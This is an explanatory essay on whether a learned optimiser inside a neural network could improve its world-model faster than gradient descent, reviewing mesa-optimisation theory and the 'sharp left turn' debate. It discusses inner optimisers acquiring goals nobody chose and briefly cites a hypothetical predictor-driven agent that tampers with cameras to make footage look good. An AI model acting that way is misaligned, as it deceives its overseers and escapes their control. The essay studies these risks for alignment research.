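# Can a learned optimiser inside a model improve a world-model faster than gradient descent?

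## What is a learned optimiser, and how does it differ from the training that produced it?

A learned optimiser is an optimising process that training produces inside a machine-learning model. Training is also an optimiser, but engineers write and control it. Learned optimisers are a concern in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because they may have goals their developers did not choose. Some alignment theorists also think a learned optimiser would improve the model's picture of the world faster than the training that built it. Judging that claim requires knowing what a training step does, what a model can change while it runs, and what "faster" could mean.

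### One step of training

A neural network is a large formula containing adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function turns the gap between the network's prediction and the right answer into a single number, and training looks for weights that make the average loss over many examples small. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), write one step of it as

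$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \nabla f_{i_k}(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights at step $k$, $i_k$ is an example picked at random, and $f_{i_k}$ is the loss on that example. The gradient $\nabla f_{i_k}$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The step size $\alpha_k$ sets how far to move against the slope. (In practice engineers average the gradient over a batch of examples.)

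A network with a single weight predicts $y = wx$, and its loss is half the squared error. It trains on one example, $x = 2$, $y = 6$, so the right weight is 3. Starting from $w = 1$, the network predicts 2, so the error is −4 and the loss is 8. The slope of the loss is the error times the input, −8. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is $1 - 0.1 \times (-8) = 1.8$, which raises the prediction to 3.6 and cuts the loss to 2.88. A second step takes the weight to 2.28. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error. Bigger steps can fail to reach the right weight. With a step size of 0.5, the weight alternates between 1 and 5 forever.

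### What changes while a model runs

At runtime the weights stay fixed and only the activations change. These are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from its input and then discards. The one-weight network can't learn from its input this way, because it multiplies every input by the same number. But a language model given the pairs "2 goes to 6, 1 goes to 3" and then the number 5 can answer 15, although none of its weights stores the multiplier for this particular puzzle. It computes the multiplier from the input and holds it in its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning.

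A learned optimiser would supposedly improve the world-model, which is whatever in a system represents how its environment works and lets it predict what comes next. Suppose a network receives the first frames of a video in which someone throws a ball, and has to produce the next frame. Copying the last frame gives a fairly low loss, because most pixels do not change. To do better, the network needs some representation of where the ball is, how fast it is moving and the fact that things fall. Some researchers ask for more than prediction. *World Models must live in Parallel Worlds* also requires that a world-model can simulate what would happen if things were different.

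Finding out whether a network has a good world-model is a research problem, because nobody builds a separate, labelled part of the network to hold one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies environments with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, as in some games and in street navigation. These environments are simple enough for the question to have a definite answer. The paper's metrics draw on a theorem that says, roughly, that two histories ending in the same state allow exactly the same continuations. A network that has recovered the rules should therefore treat those two histories alike.

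A world-model for video includes knowledge that holds for every video, such as that balls fall, and knowledge that holds only for the current one, such as that this apparent ball is a balloon. The general knowledge is worth storing in the weights, and SGD improves it in small steps. The network can get the specific knowledge only from the frames, and a process at runtime can improve it immediately. That process may even work out something general, but the discovery is lost when the activations are discarded unless something stores it.

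### Base optimiser and learned optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the standard terms. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The base optimiser is the learning algorithm that sets a network's weights, usually some form of gradient descent. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta").

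Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser by its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the optimising. Most image classifiers don't run a search either. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best one does, so it counts as an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the term refers to the algorithm the network implements, not to a small agent inside it. Their example from nature is evolution, a base optimiser that produced human brains, which themselves optimise for goals that can differ from reproductive fitness.

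SGD can correct how a model handles a situation only after the model has produced its output, whereas a learned optimiser can make adjustments beforehand.

### Three places where inner optimisation can happen

The smallest place a learned optimiser could run is a single forward pass, the computation from input to output that, in a language model, produces the next word or piece of a word. The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) gives an illustrative limit of about 50 serial steps, each with up to 100 million multiplications and additions. Having so much computation in each step but so few steps suits parallel rules of thumb better than long chains of trial and comparison.

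Inner optimisation can also continue across a long input, as each new part of the sequence gives the model more data to refine a temporary picture of what is generating it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) describes how a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, could do this. The network would build a small predictive model of the current sequence and adjust that model's parameters by gradient descent on the prediction errors so far. These parameters are "fast weights", held in the transformer's short-term memory while its trained weights stay the same. One simplified attention layer (the component that lets a transformer draw on earlier parts of its input) is enough to carry out one such step, so extra layers allow more steps. Experiments are needed to show whether networks actually learn procedures like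 this.

A learned optimiser has the most room to work in written reasoning. A model that writes out intermediate steps reads them back on later passes, so the depth of the network no longer limits the length of a chain of thought. The model can propose a hypothesis, check it against the data, drop it and try another. With tools, it can also run code or carry out an experiment that yields data it wasn't given. It could even use gradient descent, by writing a script that fits a small model to the data. The comparison would then be between a reasoner equipped with gradient descent and gradient descent alone.

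### What counts as an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and people in the field have argued over theirs ever since. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objected that their definition covers only half of what people mean by the word. Selection means trying out candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best, as in simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a candidate solution and scores the result. Control means steering towards a target along the one path actually taken, as a thermostat does, or a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly several routes and compare them. A guided missile may even carry a simple world-model that tracks the target, but if it computes its course from a formula without comparing options, it would not be an optimiser under the 2019 definition.

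One category can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller because each move it plays is final, but it chooses each move by selecting among thousands of simulated continuations. Demski thinks putting search inside a controller is the best way we know of to make a very powerful one.

In the comments under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov says that a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By that measure, a person who weighs a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that what matters is whether the process is general, meaning that it accepts problems from a broad class and returns solutions. He added that good general problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argued that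 the official definition of a mesa-optimiser seems to exclude humans, its own prototype, because people usually consider three or four options at most and have no explicit objective that anyone could identify. One commenter answered that a prisoner might spend only an hour a day planning an escape and otherwise live like everyone else, but the prison architect would still have to worry about that hour.

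The disagreement affects how people interpret experiments. When small transformers turned out to imitate gradient descent on simple regression problems, the researcher davidad called this strong evidence that mesa-optimisers are real. The blogger nostalgebraist, discussing *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, thought it was "vacuous" to call such a thing an optimiser.

The wide sense of "optimiser" is more useful for a question about speed because it includes networks that update their picture of a sequence by a fixed formula, without comparing candidates. Such a network might still learn faster than SGD. The optimiser also doesn't need to be an agent. A comment on *Two senses of "optimizer"* reserves the word "agent" for an optimiser that searches over what its own action should be, and a process could improve a world-model without doing that.

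### In what sense training is blind

Alignment writers often group SGD with evolution as "blind" optimisation, in contrast to deliberation, which is partly right. Blind optimisation makes local or random changes and keeps or reinforces them according to their measured effect, without any model of why they work. Deliberative search chooses what to try next by reasoning about a model of the problem. In the one-weight example, SGD computes a slope of −8 at $w = 1$, which gives the direction and steepness at that point but not the location of the answer. Someone who understands the problem writes $2w = 6$ and divides. SGD has no model of the problem to reason about, and it does not choose which example would be most informative to see next.

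But SGD has exact information about the local slope, while an evolutionary method has only scores. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network to get the slope for every weight in one pass. With one weight, having only scores hardly matters, because testing $w = 0.9$ and $w = 1.1$ gives losses of 8.82 and 7.22, and the difference between them reveals the slope of −8. But with billions of weights, there are billions of directions to test.

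*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a network whose weights all receive small random changes at once, with each mutation kept or rejected according to its effect on the loss. In the limit of small mutations, and averaged over many runs, the network follows the path of gradient descent. Individual runs are extremely noisy. If every mutation that raises the loss is rejected, the paper's formulas imply that a network with a million weights moves downhill by about 0.4 times the mutation size per trial, and in random directions by about 700 times the mutation size. The result covers only the simplest kind of evolution, a single network with small mutations. Populations whose members exchange information, or mutations that change the network's structure, do not reduce to gradient descent.

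One way to reduce the noise is to test many randomly altered copies of the model. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch this way, scoring up to 1,048,576 copies per update on a batch of only 16 pieces of data. They concluded that pretraining this way needs large populations. Their model ended with a slightly lower prediction error than a transformer trained by backpropagation (3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte), but the two had different architectures and number formats, so this is not evidence that evolution works better than gradient descent. A clearer advantage of evolution is that it works where no gradient is available. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a case where the reward depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its answer to a separate question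 about its own knowledge, and backpropagation cannot connect the two.

Optimisers also vary in how much they deliberate. Demski points to search algorithms that build a statistical model of which regions score well and use it to decide where to look next. A learned optimiser need not deliberate at all. The process that von Oswald and colleagues describe is itself gradient descent, run on activations, and it has no more foresight than the training that produced it. An argument based on the power of deliberate reasoning therefore applies only to learned optimisers that deliberate, and finding another kind inside a network does little to support it.

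### Three yardsticks for "faster"

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a pattern common to markets, organisms and machine learning, in which a slow outer process grounded in real outcomes trains a fast inner process that may be misguided. "Fast" here means that the inner process needs few examples. Speed can be measured in several ways, and a learner can be faster than another by one measure but slower by a different one.

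Sample efficiency is improvement per example or trial. It matters most where data is scarce or each trial takes a lot of time or money. SGD can use an example more than once, so a comparison has to specify whether it counts distinct examples or every use of them. In the one-weight problem, SGD gets within 1% of the right answer after nine steps on the same pair of numbers, while algebra uses that pair once. The two methods are therefore equally efficient per distinct example, but algebra is nine times as efficient per use.

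Compute efficiency is improvement per unit of computation. A single update to a large network takes a lot of computation, but so does a long stretch of written reasoning, and a reasoner that keeps no record has to repeat the work every time the same problem comes up. The comparison also depends on whether the computation used in training is included. A trained model may solve a new puzzle in seconds, but only after months of training. That training can be left out when deciding what to do next with an existing model, but it should be included when asking which method learns more from scratch.

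Lasting effect is what remains after the episode ends. Activations are lost when the run ends. Notes in a file survive, but they only help if a later run opens the file and uses them well. A change to the weights affects every later run without any lookup, so a small, clumsy SGD update can be more useful over time than a brilliant inference that was never recorded.

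## What is the argument that a learned optimiser would improve a world-model faster than training does?

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis made the argument in a short 2022 post, *Are Generative World Models a Mesa-Optimization Risk?* A generative world-model is one that can produce what comes next, such as the rest of a video. Ruthenis asked whether developers who want only such a model, without goals or plans, might still get a learned optimiser from training, and thought it plausible. The key claim is that a capable enough optimiser inside the model would improve the world-model faster than SGD does.

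The example in the post is a predictor that receives the first part of a surveillance video and has to produce the rest. Ruthenis took it from a longer thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined training a model to predict what cameras will record, then searching for actions whose predicted footage looks good. They worried that some of these actions would only tamper with the cameras. Ruthenis kept the predictor and dropped the search for actions, so the set-up doesn't require a planner.

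### The premises

Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers cannot train directly for a good world-model. They can only train for a proxy, such as accurate prediction of the second part of the video.
2. Each SGD step makes whatever small change reduces the loss most at that moment, so the model first acquires shallow rules of thumb tied to a crude world-model.
3. Deliberate reasoning is more powerful than blind optimisation, including SGD and evolution.
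4. An inner optimiser that reasoned well enough would therefore improve the world-model faster than SGD, and would predict better from the same data.
5. A series of small improvements can lead from the early rules of thumb to such an optimiser.
6. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, regardless of the goals of the process that lowers it.

The conclusion is that training for a superhumanly good world-model could plausibly produce an inner optimiser with goals that nobody chose.

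Premise 1 matters because it isn't obvious why a system that only has to model the world would have any use for goals. The loss measures the footage the system produces, so any internal process that produces accurate footage scores equally well, including one with goals. Good output doesn't guarantee a world-model either. A chess endgame database plays perfectly by looking up stored positions but contains no concepts of chess.

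Ruthenis thought the decisive solution would be to obtain the world-model directly, and proposed a way to do this in *Research Agenda* (2025), using a compression process that outputs a human-readable world-model with no agent attached. A commenter doubted that this could work. The world contains endless detail to study, down to the wrinkles in shirts, and the commenter thought that only an agent that wants something has a reason to study one thing rather than another. Ruthenis replied that people could make that choice by selecting the training data. In the surveillance example they have already done so, since the predictor cannot choose its videos. An inner optimiser there would have to do better than SGD through inference alone, without the help of well-chosen experiments.

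For premise 3, Ruthenis points to the "sharp left turn", a hypothesised moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly become general. This idea draws on a comparison with how human learning overtook evolution. The premise is only as strong as that comparison unless learning theory or experiments support it independently.

### The early stage

Ruthenis's *Convergence Towards World-Models* (2022) gives a fuller account of the rules of thumb. It treats a world-model as a set of correlations that grows outwards from what the system can observe directly. A video predictor might first learn that most pixels stay the same from one frame to the next, then learn about moving shapes, and only later learn about people and their errands. A rule of thumb can use only the part of the world-model that exists when the rule forms.

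Training gives more weight to rules that help, which can keep a mediocre rule in place when a better one appears. Suppose "people keep walking the way they are going" gives the right answer 95% of the time. A later rule that infers where each person wants to go can only improve the other 5%, so training only weakly favours the switch. In September 2025 Quanta Magazine reported that generative AI systems appeared to learn "bags of heuristics", scores of disconnected rules of thumb, instead of world-models. That fits premise 2, but it makes premise 5 harder to believe, because an inner optimiser would also have to displace rules that already work. Ruthenis accepts that the early rules may stagnate.

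### From reflexes to planning

Ruthenis was unsure whether rules of thumb would ever grow into a general problem-solver, since predicting video may never require anything so advanced. An earlier post, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* (2022), describes how this might happen in a model trained to play platform games. Ruthenis calls the account "highly speculative" and expects the details to be wrong.

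The model begins with reflexes. It jumps when a projectile approaches and moves right when the goal is on the right. These rules are enough as long as the game stays the same.

Then the jump height starts to vary from level to level. The model learns to check its jump at the start of each level and adjust its other movements to match. It is now learning at runtime, but only trivially, because just one number changes and the model already learned the formula for responding to it during training.

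Next, abilities combine, so that in each level some movement command, perhaps the jump, also fires a shot. The levels contain enemies to kill, vases to leave intact and ceilings with spikes. A model that shoots whenever it jumps must keep away from vases and avoid attacking under spikes, which its separate rules for jumping and shooting don't cover. Training could store a response to every combination if there were only a few, but twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At some point it takes less memory to store a procedure for working out the response. That procedure needs a goal against which to judge whether a change in behaviour is an improvement. In this stage, which Ruthenis calls "live-fire re-training", the model tries things out in the level and adjusts to the results.

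Trying things out can break a vase or kill the character, so the model would do better to practise in imagination first. It already has rules about spikes, vases and shots, and it can put them together into a rough imaginary level. Its weights stay frozen while it practises, but Ruthenis explains in a footnote that it would pass a summary of what it had worked out to its later forward passes. The imaginary level is generic at first. When objects also start to combine (poisoned spikes, an enemy hiding in a vase), the model has to revise the imaginary level to fit the real one by building new concepts out of old ones.

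When the imaginary level is close enough to the model's surroundings, the model can plan by imagining a series of actions and trying a different series if the imagined result is bad. When the plan and the old reflexes disagree, training shifts weight towards whichever does better. Ruthenis expects training to favour planning, because a planner takes the agent into unfamiliar situations, where fixed rules fail and planning becomes even more valuable.

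In Ruthenis's account, deliberation develops late. Ruthenis describes the inner process at the live-fire stage as blind, equivalent to an SGD step the model performs on itself. The power of reasoning therefore can't explain why training would build that stage or the ones before it. Each of these stages has to lower the loss on its own, and in this account they do so because the rules of the game keep changing.

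*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (2022), the post on which Ruthenis based the story, makes the same point about variety using CoinRun, a real platform game whose levels vary but whose rules do not. An agent trained on it learned to recognise coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Ruthenis thought the rest of what it had learned was only a messy set of rules specific to CoinRun. Training on a thousand games with different rules might instead produce a model that can work out how to win any game it is given, because storing a thousand sets of rules would take a lot of memory. Such a model might also manage a game it had not been trained on.

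Surveillance video is somewhere in between. Gravity works the same way in every clip, but people are less predictable, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that modelling them could itself encourage inner optimisation. Humans often act as optimisers, so a system that predicts them probably has to reason about optimisation, and it could use the same machinery to optimise. But the last step of the platform story does not apply to video. A planner in a game can lead the agent into situations that reward planning, whereas a video predictor takes no actions, so improving its predictions does not change the videos it is trained on.

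Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) gives some support for the early steps of the argument, at least for agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which learn from rewards. According to the post, such an agent develops a second learning algorithm in its activations when its observations carry information about reward and its own past actions, its memory persists over time, and its training covers a range of tasks. Most interesting RL set-ups meet these conditions. Even a single maze counts as a range of tasks if the starting point varies.

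The evidence that such agents plan is much weaker. Conjecture cites agents that behave as if they were planning, but calls this weak evidence because nobody had shown a planning algorithm inside them. It puts more trust in a theoretical argument. An agent that doesn't know which of several mazes it is in should ideally work out the best move in each, then weight those moves by how likely each maze is. It could approximate this by imagining a few likely mazes and the consequences of moving in each, which would be a kind of planning. It could also learn a shortcut that goes straight to a good move. Both approximate the same ideal, so we can't tell from the theory which one training would produce.

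### What Ruthenis concedes

Ruthenis raises several difficulties with their own argument in the 2022 post on generative world-models. One is that SGD draws on every video in the training set, while the inner optimiser has only one data point, the part of a video it has just received. Ruthenis admits that the inner optimiser therefore "might not actually be quite as good as the SGD".

One data point can still contain a lot of information. Ten minutes of video at 25 frames per second is 15,000 frames, and each can be used to test the model's prediction from the frames before it. An optimiser could learn from them that a guard passes every four minutes, but not how people in the building behave during a fire, unless one breaks out in the video. A training set of a million videos, however, may well include some fires.

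Another difficulty is that SGD would have to build parts of a world-model into the weights before it could start building an inner optimiser. Ruthenis suggests that these two problems may cancel out, because by then the optimiser would have the statistics that SGD had already gathered from other videos. This is a reasonable answer if the question is how well the optimiser can interpret one video, but it also means that much of the optimiser's success comes from the training it is supposed to outperform.

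Ruthenis also notes that a penalty on slow models would disfavour the optimiser, because working out a world-model and then running it takes longer than running one that already exists. An optimiser might be an exception if it were clever enough to devise a faster world-model than SGD could easily find.

### Three different claims

"Improve the world-model faster than the SGD" could mean more than one thing, and the argument needs separate support for each of these claims:

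- **(a)** Within an episode, the inner optimiser infers more from its input than SGD would from the same input.
- **(b)** The inner optimiser adds more lasting knowledge than the whole training run does.
- **(c)** Training would therefore select for the inner optimiser.

The one-weight network shows how they differ. One SGD step on the pair "2 goes to 6" moved its weight only from 1 to 1.8. A larger network that has learned to divide gets the right multiplier, 3, as soon as it receives the same pair in its input, so claim (a) is true in this case. Whether it is true of realistic problems depends on when a reasoner needs less data than gradient descent in theory, and on whether anything in trained networks achieves this in practice.

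But the dividing network loses the 3 when the episode ends, so it has stored no more about multipliers after a thousand episodes than after one. If the next input contains no solved pair, it has nothing to divide, while a network with 3 stored in its weight can still answer. So (b) is false, even though the dividing network beat SGD in every episode.

Memory that carried over between episodes would change this. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues called a network that could store its state from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical", but a model can now keep notes in a file. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* lists long-term memory among the things that make one agent more powerful than another, and an agent whose memory is regularly wiped would be badly hampered. Claim (b) therefore depends on whether a model can keep what it learns at runtime.

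Claim (c) does not depend on (b), since an optimiser that forgets everything can still lower the loss within each episode. But it doesn't follow from (a) either. If the multiplier is 3 in every training puzzle, a network that stores 3 and a network that divides both have a loss of zero. Division doesn't reduce the loss any further, and a stored number is much easier for SGD to find. If the multiplier is 2 in half the puzzles and 4 in the other half, the best single number to store is still 3. With an input of 2, that network's prediction is always off by 2, so its loss is 2. The dividing network's loss is still zero, so division now lowers the training loss.

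Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model of this effect. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit means halving the number of candidates still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It costs training $f(x)$ bits to build an inner optimiser that can supply $x$ bits at runtime, and training spreads the rest of its effort over all $N$ situations. The total for each situation is

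$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

An extra bit of optimisation at runtime is worth having as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits of training. Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 situations, the best choice is $x = 5$, which gives 102.5 bits per situation compared with 100 without an inner optimiser, so the inner optimiser makes little difference. With 40 situations, the best choice is $x = 20$, which gives 35 bits per situation compared with 25. The inner optimiser then supplies 20 of the 35 bits in each situation, but everything that lasts still comes from the 1,000 bits of training, 400 of which went into building the optimiser.

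The formula leaves out the computation needed to run the optimiser, and it assumes that training can pick the best value of $x$. Whether real training would find an inner optimiser and keep it depends partly on how strongly training favours simple models, which would help the optimiser, and fast models, which would not. It also depends on whether SGD has a path to the optimiser along which the loss falls fairly steadily. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. For example, half of a division procedure does not get the model partway to the right multiplier, so SGD may have no gradient to follow.

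## Does human learning outrunning evolution support the argument?

The "sharp left turn" that Ruthenis cites in support of premise 3 comes from Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, and people then gained abilities such as flight far faster than evolution could have added them. Soares expects some AI system to make a similar jump and start performing well in fields such as physics and bioengineering, far outside the situations its training covered.

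Humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares also points to airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, where humans with machines far outperform every other animal. The proposed explanation is that many different environments reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so even a process without foresight can find them. Soares's larger worry is that an AI's goals would diverge from its training, as human goals did from reproductive fitness, but this is separate from how fast an inner learner improves.

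Soares expected sceptics to answer that natural selection was a poor optimiser, or that the real breakthrough was culture, and chose not to argue the point in that post. The best-known reply combines these two objections.

### Learning that dies with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) describes the argument much as Ruthenis does. But he thinks human history doesn't support it, because the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks.

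Pope argues that in most species, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when the generation dies. Only a slight change in the mix of genes carries over. Humans pass on part of their learning through culture, so each generation can build on what earlier ones learned.

Pope roughly estimates the difference. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

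The arithmetic is right: twenty years is about 631 million seconds, which gives 1.26 billion brain updates at one every half second, and a ten-thousandth of that is 126,000. But the comparison treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks this is, if anything, generous to evolution, because the brain probably uses a stronger optimiser. It could instead be unfair to evolution, since a generation of selection tests a whole population and can shift many genes at once, whereas half a second of experience may teach a person nothing. If one generation of selection achieved as much as 126,000 brain updates, culture would have no advantage.

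The figure of one part in 10,000 is also a guess, and it should count only new knowledge, because much of what parents teach came from their own parents. Even if only one part in ten million were both new and lasting, culture would still make 126 updates per generation. So culture is faster than evolution over a wide range of assumptions, but the factor of 100,000 shouldn't be taken as an estimate.

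A rat can learn to avoid a food after a single illness, whereas natural selection would need many generations to build in the same aversion. Rats have been able to learn faster than they evolve for a very long time, yet they have not accumulated a body of knowledge. So for rats, claim (a) is true and claim (b) is false.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model, and the updates stay in its weights. They don't run billions of steps of inner learning, delete the result and then make one small outer update. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each one uses several times more computation than the last. If the factor were ten, reusing all the computation spent on earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

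Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. Pope cites a technique for teaching models to adapt quickly that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, which is far less than a billion times more. Later work removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly, for example if AI systems did AI research or looked for new data to learn from. But neither would make use of a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost, so Pope expects a smaller jump than the one humans got from culture.

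### Was culture the missing piece?

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Pope has the biology wrong. Animals have many ways of passing things to their young besides genes. Parents teach by example, hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Such methods are so clearly beneficial that they have evolved again and again, so it would be surprising if an enormous gain of the same kind had remained untapped.

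Kulveit gives the example of mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex do this. If that many neurons can serve imitation, monkeys could already pass a lot of information between generations, yet they have no civilisation.

Pope replied that these older channels already carry as much as they can, so the head start they give each generation doesn't grow. Kulveit doubted that they had reached this limit, because a monkey could probably learn more by imitation than it does. On this view, animals stop at the point where the drawbacks of passing on more would outweigh the benefits.

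A simple model shows how each generation can pass on a lot without knowledge continuing to build up. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful facts and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If the share is half, knowledge levels off at 20 facts. At 90% it levels off at 100, and at 99% it levels off at 1,000. It grows without limit only if nothing is lost. Animals could therefore have had non-genetic inheritance for a long time without accumulating much knowledge, which fits Pope's account. But a modest improvement in retention can raise the limit greatly, which makes it harder to rule out sudden jumps elsewhere.

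Kulveit prefers to think of culture as a second evolutionary search. People copy ideas from one another, and once each person who holds an idea passes it to more than one other on average, the idea can spread and change as genes do. That search found fire, language and trade. Nobody knows whether it was set off by a wider channel between brains, a particular invention such as symbolic language, or something else. Kulveit concludes that we don't understand the human case well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

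### How much evidence is one case?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence. He argued that if civilisation had developed through small, steady gains over millions of years, people would think a sudden jump in AI less likely. Since the opposite happened, they should think such a jump more likely.

Pope answered that we should expect the human jump once culture could draw on that wasted learning, whether or not inner learners generally tend to outpace the outer optimiser. If the jump is equally likely either way, it can't be evidence for either side. Pope thought the imaginary slow civilisation was close to impossible, and said that living in one would overturn nearly everything Pope believes about how optimisers gain abilities.

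The disagreement depends on how sure one is of Pope's explanation. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief in a general tendency that would have made the human jump certain. If Pope's mechanism also made the jump certain, the belief stays at 20%. If it gave the jump only a 50% chance, the belief should rise to 33%. Kulveit's doubts about what happened in prehistory therefore weaken Pope's conclusion even if Pope's account is the best available. Human history is probably still some evidence for the general tendency, though weak.

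Mowshowitz also questioned why an inner optimiser would need billions of times more optimisation power than the outer one, as Pope's conditions for repeating the human case require. In his view, being better at the relevant task should be enough. Pope replied that the conditions covered only what it would take to repeat the human mechanism. That is a fair defence, but it leaves open the possibility most relevant here, that an inner learner gets more out of each example and so doesn't need vastly more steps than the outer one.

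### What learning needs besides a way to pass it on

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope's account of human progress is incomplete. Progress requires people to come up with ideas and pass them on, to pick out the good ones, and to build on those. Byrnes thinks Pope discusses the first requirement at length and omits the other two.

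Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. For most of history, mathematicians had no software to check their proofs and relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Natural selection has no equivalent, because it filters variants only by how well the organism does.

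Pope had said that a system that is better at judging outputs than producing them can teach itself by generating many attempts, scoring them and learning from the best. Byrnes accepts this but adds that human discernment improves with practice, even without an outside source of right answers. People also use it to choose which experiments are worth doing, which is why some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

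Byrnes raises the objection that fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and macroeconomics, have made little progress, and concedes some truth in it. Discernment can go wrong for a long time when nothing checks it. Mathematics may be unusual in how much progress people can make by thinking without gathering data.

In early 2025 Byrnes thought publicly available AI models lacked selection that accumulates. A model could detect a mistake while working on a problem, but it couldn't correct its permanent store of knowledge as a person can. If he was right, AI systems still had a transition ahead of them, and Pope was wrong to think that they had already gained everything culture gave humans.

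### A small model of learning inside evolution

Human prehistory is hard to test, but the interaction between inner learning and blind outer search is easy to simulate. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates organisms with 20 genes, each controlling one connection in a small neural network. The network helps an organism only if all 20 connections are right, so getting 19 right is worth no more than getting none. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements works, and evolution alone cannot favour those that are nearly right.

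A gene can set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it as a switch that the organism sets by learning. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the details. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gene starts with a 25% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being a switch. Every organism gets 1,000 trials in its lifetime. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and if it finds the working arrangement, it stops. Its fitness, which determines its chances of becoming a parent, is

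$$F = 1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes but none of the switch settings their parents learned.

One wrong gene makes success impossible. For organisms without any, the formula gives these averages:

| Genes left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
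|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten switches tends to leave more offspring than one with five correct genes and 15 switches, so selection can favour correct genes before all 20 are in place. This is known as the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could steer evolution without writing any learned trait into the genes.

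In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) reports that the wrong genes disappear by about generation 20, leaving roughly 55% correct genes and 45% switches. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* reports an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, as the formula predicts for an organism with nine switches. Fifty generations amount to 50,000 organisms, less than a twentieth of the number of possible arrangements.

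Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its genes. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this claim was too strong. By their calculation, a perfect organism is so much fitter than the others that it should leave an average of 20/19 perfect offspring, slightly more than one. In their simulation without learning, the right genes took over the whole population within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs, so learning isn't indispensable here. It is still a large help, because evolution without it did poorly. Each run produced 150,000 organisms, and that many random guesses would find the target about 13% of the time.

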